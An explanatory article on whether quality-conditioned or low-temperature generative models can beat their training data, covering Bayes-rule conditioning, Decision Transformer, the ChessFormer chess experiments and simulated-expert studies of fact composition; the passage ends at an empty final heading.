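# Whether quality-conditioned generative models can surpass the best examples in their training data

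## What quality conditioning is, and what it means to surpass the data

Quality conditioning is a way of training and using generative models, which are programs that learn from examples to produce new ones of the same kind. In training, every example comes with a label for how good it is, such as an essay's mark, a chess player's rating or the points someone won in a video game. Afterwards, the user chooses a label and the model generates an output to match. Researchers have tried this with games, simulated robots, molecules and ordinary text, mostly choosing a high label. It is less clear how good the output can get, and whether it can surpass the best example the model learned from.

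Much of the interest in this limit comes from language models, which learn by predicting human text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether predicting that text could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. In an interview the same year, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that a smart enough network could probably extrapolate how a person of great insight would behave, even if no such person exists. The essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* is more cautious, predicting that models conditioned on high reward should reach the upper end of human ability but not get much further.

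### Learning by imitation

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text x, with tokens x1 to xn, gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × … × p(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

The vertical bar means "given". To generate a text, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A token can be a word, a chess move or a joystick position.

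Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the tokens that came next in the data. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the data. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, regardless of how good the writing is. If seven in ten authors follow a certain opening with a cliché, the best-fitting model follows it with the cliché seven times in ten.

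Imitation learning is learning to perform a task by copying someone's behaviour. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) mentions a common confusion about how an imitator could match or outperform its expert. Part of the explanation is that there is rarely just one expert. A language model imitates a group of people, as Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and a group can sometimes do better than any of its members.

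Plain imitation of a group is not enough to surpass its best member, however. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers several sources that all respond to the same situations equally often. A source is a person or program that produced part of the training data. The model that fits the combined data perfectly is the average of the sources, so its expected quality is the average of theirs and cannot exceed that of the best source. This argument fails if the people who know a topic best also write most about it. When all sources respond equally often, something must change between training and output for the model to beat its best source, such as the temperature or the quality label, both of which a user can change.

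### Temperature

Temperature is a number T that the user sets when generating, without retraining anything. It reshapes the probability p(y) of each candidate token y:

new probability of y ∝ p(y)^(1/T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After raising every probability to the power 1/T, the program rescales them so that they again add up to one. T = 1 leaves the model unchanged. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the method approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, as T approaches zero. A token with zero probability still has zero probability at every finite temperature, so changing the temperature cannot make the model produce it. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*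 (2026) makes this point about perfectly learned languages.

A low temperature therefore favours common choices, and whether those are good depends on the data. It also acts on one token at a time, so it doesn't always favour the most likely whole text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show this with two-letter texts. If a model produces "ab", "ba" and "bb" in the proportions 40:25:25, the most likely text is "ab". Squaring the weights of whole texts favours "a" as the first letter, by 1,600 to 1,250. Temperature sampling at T = 0.5 instead squares the total weight of each first letter, which is 40 for "a" and 50 for "b", so it favours "b".

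### Labels, returns and Bayes' rule

The simplest way to condition a model on quality is to give it the quality label as an additional input. The model still trains by next-token prediction, but with the label available at every step, so it learns p(x | label), the probability of a text given its label. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes this set-up for control codes, such as codes for a text's topic or tone, and a quality score is another such code.

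In games and robot control, the label is usually a return, which is the total reward collected in an episode, or one run of the task. The return-to-go at a given step is the reward collected from that step onward. An episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 has a return of 5, and its returns-to-go at the three steps are 5, 3 and 3. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network on sequences in which every step consists of the return-to-go, the state of the environment and the action. To run the network, the user enters a desired return. The network picks an action, the program subtracts the resulting reward from the desired return, and the network picks its next action with the remainder as the new label.

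Bayes' rule tells us what such a model is aiming at:

p(x | label) = p(label | x) × p(x) / p(label)

The denominator is the same for every x, so p(x | label) ∝ p(label | x) × p(x). Each output's probability is its frequency in the data multiplied by the chance that it carries the label, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If every output has one fixed score, that chance is one for outputs with the requested score and zero for all others, so the matching outputs keep their relative proportions and the rest drop out. A perfectly fitted model, given a label that occurs in the data, therefore generates only outputs that carry that label. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same result for actions, where the conditioned model re-weights each action in the data by how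 often the requested return followed it.

The rule can also serve as a recipe. *FUDGE* (2021) leaves an ordinary language model as it is and adds a classifier, a second model that estimates from the text so far whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. Multiplying the two predictions gives the conditional distribution without any labelled training of the language model itself. The target is the same as before, and so is the dependence on p(x): an output to which the language model gives no probability gets none after the multiplication either. (Real networks almost never assign an exact zero. They make bad and unfamiliar texts very improbable, which leaves a little room that the idealised argument does not have.)

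### Two authors and a hundred essays

A small invented data set illustrates the limits. Author A wrote 50 essays, of which 40 scored 7 and 10 scored 9, for an average of 7.4. Author B wrote 50 essays, all of which scored 5. The scale has no maximum, and for now the scores are accurate.

A model that fits these hundred essays perfectly and generates without a label will produce essays that average 6.2, the same as the data. That is better than B and worse than A. Lowering the temperature lowers the average in this case. If we treat all essays with the same score as a single text for simplicity, the three texts have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and at T = 0.5 the average falls to about 5.9. At a temperature near zero, the model would write only essays that score 5, since 5 is the most common score.

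When the model is asked for a 9, Bayes' rule gives each of the ten essays with that label a probability of one tenth and all the others zero, because each essay makes up one hundredth of the data. The output averages 9, which is well above both authors' averages, but A had already written every essay the model produces. The result also depends on accurate marking. If a careless marker had given a 9 to ten essays that deserved a 7, the model would draw from twenty essays with a true average of 8.

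One could get the same target without labels by discarding the other ninety essays and training on the remaining ten. In practice the results can differ a lot, because a network trained on only ten essays will barely learn to write. Chen and colleagues compared their model with imitation of only the best-scoring part of the data. On simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, the two performed almost equally, averaging 56.1 for the labelled model and 56.7 for imitation of the top 10%. On the Atari game Breakout, with one hundredth of the usual data, the labelled model scored 267.5 and imitation of the top 10% scored 28.5 (a professional player is 100 on this scale). The 267.5 is an average over three training runs that varied widely, but the gap is too large for that variation to explain. This suggests that poor episodes still show how the game works, and that a model given their labels can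 learn from them without copying them.

If the model is asked for a 12, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. No essay in the data has that score, so p(12) is zero, and so is p(12 | x) for each of the hundred essays. The training penalty doesn't determine the response either, because it only adds up terms for pairs of essay and label that occur in the data, and none of those pairs includes a 12. Two networks could fit the hundred essays equally well and respond to a 12 differently, one with an essay worth a 9 and the other with gibberish. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the missing condition return coverage, which requires the requested return to have at least some minimum probability in the data.

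The network's output for a 12 depends on how it generalises, which depends in part on how the label is encoded. *Decision Transformer* uses a linear layer to convert the return into a vector, so a 12 lies further along the same line as 5, 7 and 9, and the network may continue the trend it learned from them. If each score had its own token, the token for 12 would never have been trained, and its effect would be close to arbitrary. Strictly speaking, a request for an 8 is just as undefined, since no essay scored 8 either, but the network at least has examples on both sides to go by.

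### Four things that "surpassing the data" can mean

Someone who reports that a model surpassed its training data may be making any of four claims, and each case below must be judged against all four.

The weakest claim is that the model beats the average of the data, which is 6.2 in the example. A model can do that by copying A and ignoring B.

A stronger claim is that the model beats its best source, which here means averaging above 7.4, the better author's average. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, which a model achieves when its average reward on a set of test inputs is higher than that of each of its sources on the same inputs. Requesting a 9 achieves this purely by selection, while the chess models in the next section achieve it without quality labels. Because the definition compares averages, a model can transcend its sources while producing only the kinds of output they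 produced.

To beat the best example, a model must produce an output better than a 9. The perfectly fitted model cannot do this, but real networks do not simply reproduce stored examples. A real network might combine the argument of one essay with the style of another and earn a 10, even when the label was only a 9. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose A would write a 10 about once in 500 essays. Fifty essays by A will probably not include one, while 5,000 samples from a faithful model of A should include about ten. Those ten would beat the best example in the data, but only because the model had more tries than A.

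The last claim is that the model beat the best example because of label extrapolation, which means generating with a label above any in the data. The hope of prompting for a superior author amounts to this claim, and high scores alone cannot establish it. Testing it requires comparing the same model's output for a label of 12 with its output for a label of 9, at the same temperature and with the same number of attempts. If the label of 9 yields just as many 10s, something other than the higher label caused them.

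## Chess models trained only on weaker players' games

Chess provides the clearest case of a model outperforming the best player in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained three small language models on weak players' games, without player ratings, and then had them play at different temperatures. At a temperature close to zero, two of them played much better than any of the people whose games they had learned from. Because the models were not conditioned on quality, the study shows the effect of low temperature alone.

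### The ChessFormer experiment

Chess suits the question because the strength of the sources is known. The website Lichess gives every player a rating under a system called Glicko-2, which goes up after wins and down after losses. The average player has a rating of about 1500, and someone rated 500 points below an opponent can expect to take about 5% of the points. Zhang and colleagues started from roughly a billion games played on the site between January and October 2023. They set a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, removed the games of players above it, and trained a separate network on what remained. They call each network ChessFormer followed by its cap, so ChessFormer 1000 learned only from players rated up to 1000. (The similarly named *Chessformer* (2026) describes a different system, whose strongest version learned from games generated by a chess engine.)

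Each network has 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny for a language model. It reads a game one character at a time as text in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". It is not given the rules or shown the board, so it has to infer the position of the pieces from the moves. The text includes the result of the game, but only at the end, so the model cannot use it when choosing a move. Chess models that receive a rating as an input are a separate case.

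Zhang and colleagues rated the networks by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels. They first rated Stockfish's levels through several hundred games against Maia, a family of programs that imitate human players and have ratings on Lichess. This put levels 1, 3 and 5 at about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

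ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where the model almost always picks the most likely character, though the paper elsewhere gives ChessFormer 1000 a rating nearer 1450. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded its cap. ChessFormer 1500 never clearly exceeded its cap, even at the lowest temperature.

These ratings are less precise than 300 games would normally make them, because most of the information comes from the hundred games against the weakest opponent. A player rated 1500 should score about 43% against level 1, 12% against level 3 and 2% against level 5. Ratings also depend on the type of game. Lichess listed the Maia program trained on 1100-rated players at 1432 for blitz, which is fast chess, and at 1582 for slow games. An error of that size would matter for ChessFormer 1300, which gained about 200 points, but it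 could not account for the 450 to 500 points that ChessFormer 1000 gained.

### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best source

The failure at a temperature of 1 is what the averaging argument from the previous section predicts. To prove it in symbols, suppose there are k players, and let fi(y | x) be the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. Let r(x, y) be a number for how good that move is, such as the chance of winning after it. The average quality of player i is then

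R(fi) = average over positions x of Σy fi(y | x) × r(x, y)

where Σy means adding up over all possible moves. If every player contributes equally often to every position, the perfectly fitted model averages their probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f1(y | x) + … + fk(y | x)]

We can now put f̄ into the formula for R. The formula only multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results, so the sum over players can move to the front:

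R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f1) + … + R(fk)] ≤ the largest R(fi)

This result, Proposition 1, holds for any group of players and any measure of quality. If three players' moves give them average winning chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, a model that faithfully imitates all three averages 50%. This is true even if one player excels in positions that the other two play badly, because in those positions the model still plays like the weaker two two-thirds of the time.

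The proof assumes a fixed set of positions and scores the move in each one separately. In a real game, the model's own moves affect which positions come next, so its rating is not simply an average of its scores on individual moves. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't strictly prove what happens over a whole game, although the measured ratings agree with it.

### A low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature gets around Proposition 1 because it changes the probabilities after the model has averaged them. Suppose a position offers seven moves, and every player chooses the best one with probability 0.4 and each of the six others with probability 0.1. A perfectly fitted model has the same probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it chooses the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 73% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The model then outperforms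 every player, even though the players are all equally weak and it has no information that they lack.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players, though the best move only needs more votes than any other, and in the example 40% is enough. In a post about the study, they compare it to a complete beginner who plays chess in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players and always makes the move the audience shouts loudest. Most people in the audience will blunder at some point in the game, but they will rarely all blunder at the same moment.

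The Maia team had noticed the effect before. Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on games by players from a 100-point rating band. The lowest, trained on players rated 1100 to 1199, plays at around 1500. Zhang and colleagues say this observation was the main inspiration for their study. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain that Maia makes the average move of its players, so playing it is like playing a committee whose members' individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

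Proposition 2 generalizes the example. A model beats its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if a model that always chooses the most likely move beats that source. As the temperature falls towards zero, the move probabilities approach those of always choosing the most likely move, so the average quality does too. If that limit is above the best source's quality, the model must already beat the source at some temperature above zero and at every lower one. (The paper's temperature formula differs slightly from the usual one, but both have the same limit, and the proof depends only on that limit.) Propositions 3 and 4 each describe a case in which always choosing the most likely move beats the best source.

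Proposition 3 concerns a single player who knows the best move in every position but sometimes picks a move at random instead. If there are 20 legal moves, one of them best, and the player picks at random nine times out of ten, the best move has a probability of 14.5% and every other move has 4.5%. Because the best move is still the most likely, sampling at a low temperature recovers perfect play, even though the player usually moves at random.

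Proposition 4 covers specialists. It divides positions into separate groups and assumes that each player plays perfectly in one group and at random in the others. With four players and 20 legal moves, the best move in any position gets 28.75% (25% from the specialist and 3.75% from the other three playing at random), while each alternative gets 3.75%. At a low temperature, the model therefore plays perfectly in every group. To outperform every player, it must be tested on positions from at least two groups, because nobody can beat a specialist who is tested only on their speciality. Abreu and colleagues separately treat cases in which specialists mostly write about what they know, or in which a model has to combine their knowledge.

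Both propositions assume that wrong moves are spread evenly. The vote fails if the players' most common move is a mistake. Suppose another position has seven moves, and every player chooses a tempting mistake with probability 0.5, the best move with probability 0.3 and each of the other five with probability 0.04. Sampling at a temperature of 1 finds the best move 30% of the time. At 0.5 this falls to about 26%, and close to zero the model plays the mistake every time, which makes it worse than any of the players. If a game contained only these two kinds of position, the vote would find more best moves than sampling if more than a third of the positions were of the first kind.

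Real players share errors. Anderson and colleagues show a position in which the tempting but wrong pawn move b6 remains the predicted choice until the players' ratings reach about 1500, so a vote among weaker players would choose it. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, reports that when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. The group points out that blunders would be unpredictable if human play were a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often.

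This figure helps explain why the vote works and why it has a limit. When Maia predicts the blunder, the blunder is the most likely move, so sampling at a near-zero temperature would repeat it. In the other cases, which make up as much as three quarters of the total, the most likely move is different and often better. Weak players' errors are therefore far from the pure noise of Proposition 3, but they vary enough for a vote to remove many of them.

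The theory also differs from the actual networks by applying the temperature to whole moves, while ChessFormer chooses one character at a time. The model can therefore miss the most popular move, as happened with the likeliest two-letter text in the previous section. If 35% of players would make the same queen move and 40% would move a knight, 20% to each of two squares, the model moves a knight. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how often this occurs.

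The other difference is that the theory assumes every player has an opinion on every position. After about move 15, almost every position is new, so no player in the data has chosen a move in it. The network has to estimate from similar games how the players would have voted. That estimate is only as good as the network's ability to generalise, and if the network gets the locations of the pieces wrong, it will get the vote wrong too.

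### What changes on the board

To see where the improvement comes from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each move it made, they also sampled 100 moves from the same network in the same position at a temperature of 1. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and checked how often the model's choice was among the moves that Stockfish ranked highest.

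| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature raises the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, with a margin of 0.17, but the model makes about 38 moves per game. In most positions the temperature makes little difference, while in some, lowering it raises the chance of winning by more than five points. In one example from the paper, Black's rook stands between White's attacking piece and Black's queen, and every move except rook to e4 loses heavily. As the temperature falls, the model's probability concentrates on that move.

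Even at the lowest temperature, though, the model plays Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time, and a third of its moves are outside the top five. This is far from the idealised example, in which the most likely move is always best. Several moves can be almost equally good, so the figures somewhat understate the quality of play. Still, they suggest that the crowd is better at avoiding disasters than at finding the best move. That fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder at a key moment.

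Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea outside chess. In a simulation, five artificial experts assigned lists of 100 numbers to ten classes, each using a randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A simple model was trained on 10,000 examples, each labelled by one expert picked at random. The model beat the best expert when the experts' distortions differed enough and the temperature was low. The simulation tested transcendence directly, but the experts' errors were independent by design.

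In an experiment with language, several models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a standard test. Their answers matched the correct ones more often at lower temperatures. This experiment is less informative than the chess one because nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training data, so we don't know whether the models surpassed any of their sources.

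### Why the model capped at 1500 did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500- and 2000-rated players. If 2000-rated players are better because they know things that no 1500-rated player knows, a vote among 1500-rated players cannot supply that knowledge.

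Their evidence is a measure of how much players disagree, called normalised entropy. For a position with n legal moves, which players choose with frequencies p1 to pn, it is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + … + pn log2 pn) / log2 n

This measure of disagreement is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. In the example where the best move has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each, it is about 0.9. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each data set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per data set. Average disagreement fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

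The order is as predicted, but the explanation depends on the most popular move being a good one, and entropy measures only how the votes are spread. If the move with 40% of the votes were a blunder, the entropy would still be 0.9 and the vote would fail. Stronger players also agree more because they find the same good moves more often, so entropy would probably fall with rising ratings whether or not the explanation is correct. Positions with over 100 recorded moves come mostly from openings and endgames, while many decisive blunders happen in between. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and present the explanation as a hypothesis.

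The networks may also have reached their own ceiling. ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both ended up at around 1500, although the second learned from considerably better players. Perhaps a network of this size that isn't given the board position cannot get much beyond 1500 with this amount of training, whatever human games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same capped games would help to decide between the two explanations. If it rose clearly above 1500, the data could not have been what limited ChessFormer 1500.

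The Maia programs show a similar pattern with a different kind of network. The one trained on 1100-rated players has ratings between 1432 and 1582, depending on the type of game. The one trained on 1900-rated players has a blitz rating of 1686 on Lichess, more than 200 points below the players it learned from. Anderson and colleagues wrote that every Maia plays above the level it was trained on, which is hard to reconcile with this rating, at least for blitz. Ratings drift over time, so I would not read much into the exact size of the gap.

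Maia's results also suggest that a vote can help even when all the voters are about equally strong, since each Maia learned from players within a single band of 100 rating points. The poor result at 1900 may have to do with calculation. Strong players work out several moves ahead, but according to the project's software page, Maia Chess, users should switch off the search that would let the program do the same. A network that must choose a move without looking ahead may lose more by imitating such players badly than it gains from removing their errors.

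Later work has tested parts of this. Abreu and colleagues keep the same condition in their 2025 framework, where a low temperature helps as long as the sources' errors are uncorrelated. *CHSM8* (2026) introduces a newer chess transformer and reports a 200-game match between it and the ChessFormer capped at 1500. The newer model won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 points in Elo, an older rating system similar to Glicko-2. If that lead is comparable with the newer model's own rating of 1837, ChessFormer 1500 would be rated about 1470, which agrees with the original finding that it does not exceed its cap. The match did not test the other two caps or the effect of temperature, so it does not replicate the main result.

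*CHSM8* also contains a hint of a ceiling, because better examples alone did not make its network much stronger. It trained a base model further on the moves of one famous player at a time, including ten of today's top players. The resulting models were slightly better at predicting the moves of almost all of these players, but their playing strength stayed within 40 points of the base model's. However, a single player's games are a small dataset, so this is weak evidence about what a network could learn from millions of games.

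### Average strength and the best moves in the data

A rating sums up results over many games, so a cap of 1000 limits how well the players do on average, but not how good a single move or game can be. A player rated 1000 still scores about 5% of the points against an opponent rated 1500, and among millions of games, weak players will have played exceptionally well in some. ChessFormer 1000 clearly beats the best player in its training data, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it also beats the best example, for instance by grading games with Stockfish and comparing the model's best games with the best in the data.

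The answer may depend on whether an example is a single move or a whole game. In a familiar position, the model's most likely move is one that many people in the data have already played, so choosing it produces nothing new. But a player who finds the best move 40% of the time will find it 20 times in a row in only about one in 90 million games, while in the idealised example a model at near-zero temperature finds it every time. Such a model could play a better game than any in its data using only moves that weak players often find. The real ChessFormer is much less accurate than that, so it is unclear whether it ever plays such a game.

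Zhang and colleagues expect people who hope for or fear superintelligence to cite their result, but they state that it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of a human expert. They say it shows "just denoising of errors". If a position requires an idea that none of the players would think of, the model gives the right move almost no probability, and lowering the temperature makes the model even less likely to play it.

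## Language models trained on simulated experts with partial knowledge

The chess models improved because different players make different mistakes. A group can also beat its best member because its members know different things, but chess games don't show what each player knew. Abreu and colleagues therefore invented a world and a population of experts, so they knew exactly which facts each expert had right. They trained language models on the experts' writing, without quality labels, and looked for three kinds of gain. In denoising, the model effectively takes a vote among the experts, which cancels out individual mistakes, as in chess. In skill selection, it follows whichever expert knows the topic. In skill generalisation, it combines facts when no single expert knows them all.

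### An invented world and its experts

The world is a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, a public database, and used a language model to replace the real names with fictional ones. The resulting graph has about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts. No model could have been trained on these facts before the experiment.

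Each expert has a copy of the graph with some facts corrupted. To corrupt a fact, the program swaps one of its two entities for another of the same type, such as one country for another, so false sentences sound as natural as true ones. To write a paragraph, the program picks a random entity from the expert's copy and writes a sentence for each fact connected to that entity.

For denoising and selection, the researchers took GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on these paragraphs. They then gave it the beginning of each true sentence and checked whether it completed the sentence with a correct entity.

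### A hundred experts who are mostly wrong

In the denoising experiment, all experts know the same share of the facts, and the program draws each expert's errors independently. With 100 experts who each know only 20% of the facts, the model gets over 80% right if it always takes the most likely token. At temperature 1, its accuracy is close to the experts', as Proposition 1 predicts.

This works even though most of what the experts write about any given fact is false. On average, 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 spread their answers over all entities of the right type. If there are a thousand such entities, more than two experts rarely give the same wrong answer.

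The number of experts matters because each expert repeats the same errors. The noisy chess player in Proposition 3 picks a new random move each time, so a model can average out the noise using only that player's games. A simulated expert with a false belief about where someone died gives the same wrong place in every paragraph, so a model can correct the error only if other experts give the right one more often. If five experts each know 20% of the facts, there is a 33% chance that none of them knows a given fact.

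Voting works best when errors are independent, and the simulated experts' errors are independent by design. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which is why they examine selection.

### When the better-informed expert writes more

Take two experts, a and b. For a question x, let r_a and r_b be their chances of answering correctly, and let g_a and g_b be the probabilities that a text about x comes from a or from b. The two probabilities add up to one. A perfectly fitted model answers like a with probability g_a and like b with probability g_b, so its chance of being right is

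r_mix = g_a × r_a + g_b × r_b = ½(r_a + r_b) + ½(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

The second form splits the result into the plain average of the two experts and a bonus, which is positive when the better expert on x also writes more about x. We can now average over all test questions, using capital letters for the averages:

R_mix = ½(R_a + R_b) + ½ × mean of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

The better expert's average can be written in the same way, as ½(R_a + R_b) + ½|R_a − R_b|. The model therefore beats both experts exactly when

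mean of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > |R_a − R_b|

Theorem 2.1 in the paper states a weaker condition, that the mean on the left must be positive. Its proof adds the inequality for beating expert a to the one for beating expert b. The resulting inequality must hold if the model beats both experts, but it can also hold when the model beats only one.

Suppose half the test questions are about law and half about cryptography. A lawyer answers 90% of the law questions and 30% of the cryptography questions correctly, a cryptographer does the reverse, and each writes 80% of the texts on their own subject. Both experts average 60%. The model averages 78%, because on either subject it gives the specialist's answer four times out of five. Now suppose the lawyer learns enough cryptography to get 80% of those questions right, which raises the lawyer's average to 85%. The mean in Theorem 2.1 is still positive,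 at 0.21, but it is smaller than the gap between the experts' averages, which is 0.25. The model now averages 83%, less than the lawyer.

None of this needs a low temperature. Proposition 1 assumes that all sources respond to every input equally often, which makes g_a − g_b zero everywhere and removes the bonus. Zhang and colleagues noted that dropping this assumption might allow transcendence through "a bayesian weighting", but left the analysis to future work. The g values are that weighting, because they give the probability, by Bayes' rule, that a text on this subject comes from each expert. The model learns them in ordinary training. A quality label would shift the same weights towards the experts who earn that label most often on the subject. With or without the label, a model that can only select among the experts can do no better than the best expert on each question.

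To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters of closely connected facts and gave each expert a separate level of accuracy, s, in each cluster. Overall, every expert knew either 1% or 10% of the graph. When writing about an entity, an expert includes a fact with probability

α × s + (1 − α)

Experts write about everything equally often at α = 0, and about each cluster in proportion to how well they know it at α = 1. Accuracy rose with α across the tested range of 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge.

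A simplified calculation shows how demanding this is. If experts know some clusters perfectly and the rest not at all, the share of statements about an average fact that are true is:

| α | Each expert knows 1% | Each expert knows 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A model sampling at a temperature of 1 would score about the same as these shares. It would beat every expert in every row, but would come close to perfect only if people almost never wrote about things they didn't know. At the lower values of α, near-perfect accuracy also requires a vote. The model could in effect take one, because the non-experts' errors were still random rather than shared and the paper's default is to take the most likely token. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of denoising. A cleaner test would give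 all non-experts the same false belief and sample at a temperature of 1.

### Questions that no single expert can answer

To test generalisation, the researchers asked two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a film won. One expert knows who wrote the film and another knows which award that person won, but neither knows both. The screenwriter, whom the question doesn't name, is called the bridge.

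Each expert now knows one cluster and makes no errors. The model is larger than before, Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Besides the usual paragraphs, its training data include up to 80,000 sentences that each state a two-step fact with both halves known to the same expert. The test uses about 65,000 two-step facts whose halves are known to different experts.

The model knew nearly all the individual facts, but when it had to answer immediately, it got only 34% of the test questions right. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type for the second relation would score about 20%. If the model guessed that well, it worked out only about one in six of the remaining answers. Rewording the paragraphs in several styles raised the score to 37%, while rewording the two-step sentences made no difference. Training the model to write down the bridge before answering raised accuracy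 above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection, since each step is then a question some expert could answer.

Even 34% is a different kind of success from the earlier ones, because in the denoising and selection experiments some expert had usually already written the correct sentence. In this experiment, the training data contain the two halves of the sentence but no text that joins them.

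Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model learns to combine facts when this is simpler than memorising. Memorising takes one entry for each two-step fact, while combining takes only the single facts plus a fixed overhead for the procedure. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should start combining once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than that overhead. An entity with three facts leading to it and four leading away from it yields twelve two-step facts, so the examples can pass this threshold quickly, but only where one expert knows facts on both sides. The experiment used up to 80,000 examples against 54,500 single facts, and accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples. The low final score suggests that training a real network doesn't simply produce the solution with fewer entries.

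### Why separately learned facts often stay separate

Other experiments help explain the difficulty. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about people's spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models learned both and could name the birthplace of someone's spouse if they wrote out the steps, but without the steps they did no better than chance. Llama 3 8B, the model used for the follow-up tests, could answer some questions without the steps when both facts had appeared in the same document, and about 20% when the second fact was real knowledge from its original training. Facts held by different experts will often be in separate documents, which is the hardest of these cases.

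The type of example also matters. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and added two-step statements about some of them in nine combinations of formats. For those people, the best combination gave 76% accuracy on two-step questions that the model had not been fine-tuned on. For people who never appeared in a two-step statement, accuracy stayed at 1–2% with all nine combinations.

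Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that their network could use a first fact that had never been part of a two-step example, but only if the second fact had already served as a second step. A language model processes text through layers in order, and by the time the lower layers have identified the bridge between the two facts, only the upper layers remain to look up the second fact. Training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to do this, because the lower layers find the answer and the upper ones only pass it on.

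This may account for much of the 34%. A fact about a screenwriter's award could have been the second step in a sentence by the expert on awards, and the model could then combine it with a first step from someone else. Every additional two-step sentence may make another fact usable in this way, which would explain the steady rise in accuracy. Abreu and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for facts that had and had not been second steps, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

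With enough examples, a standard network can learn the task very well, at least in a small world. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 20,000 of the 40,000 possible two-step questions, and it answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. In the same world, three-step questions took ten times as many examples and four-step questions a hundred times as many. A group of experts is unlikely to supply that many examples for every combination of their fields.

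Changing the network can reduce the need for examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the same layers twice so that the second pass could look up facts as the first had, which greatly improved accuracy on new second steps. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used far fewer two-step examples. Its plain repeated network correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions whose bridge (the answer to the first step) had never served as a bridge in training. Two versions that passed the bridge to the second run in the same form as a word in the text reached nearly 100% when training scored only the final answer. Under ordinary next-token training, the better of the two reached 78% on average and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts.

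### Facts that nobody knew

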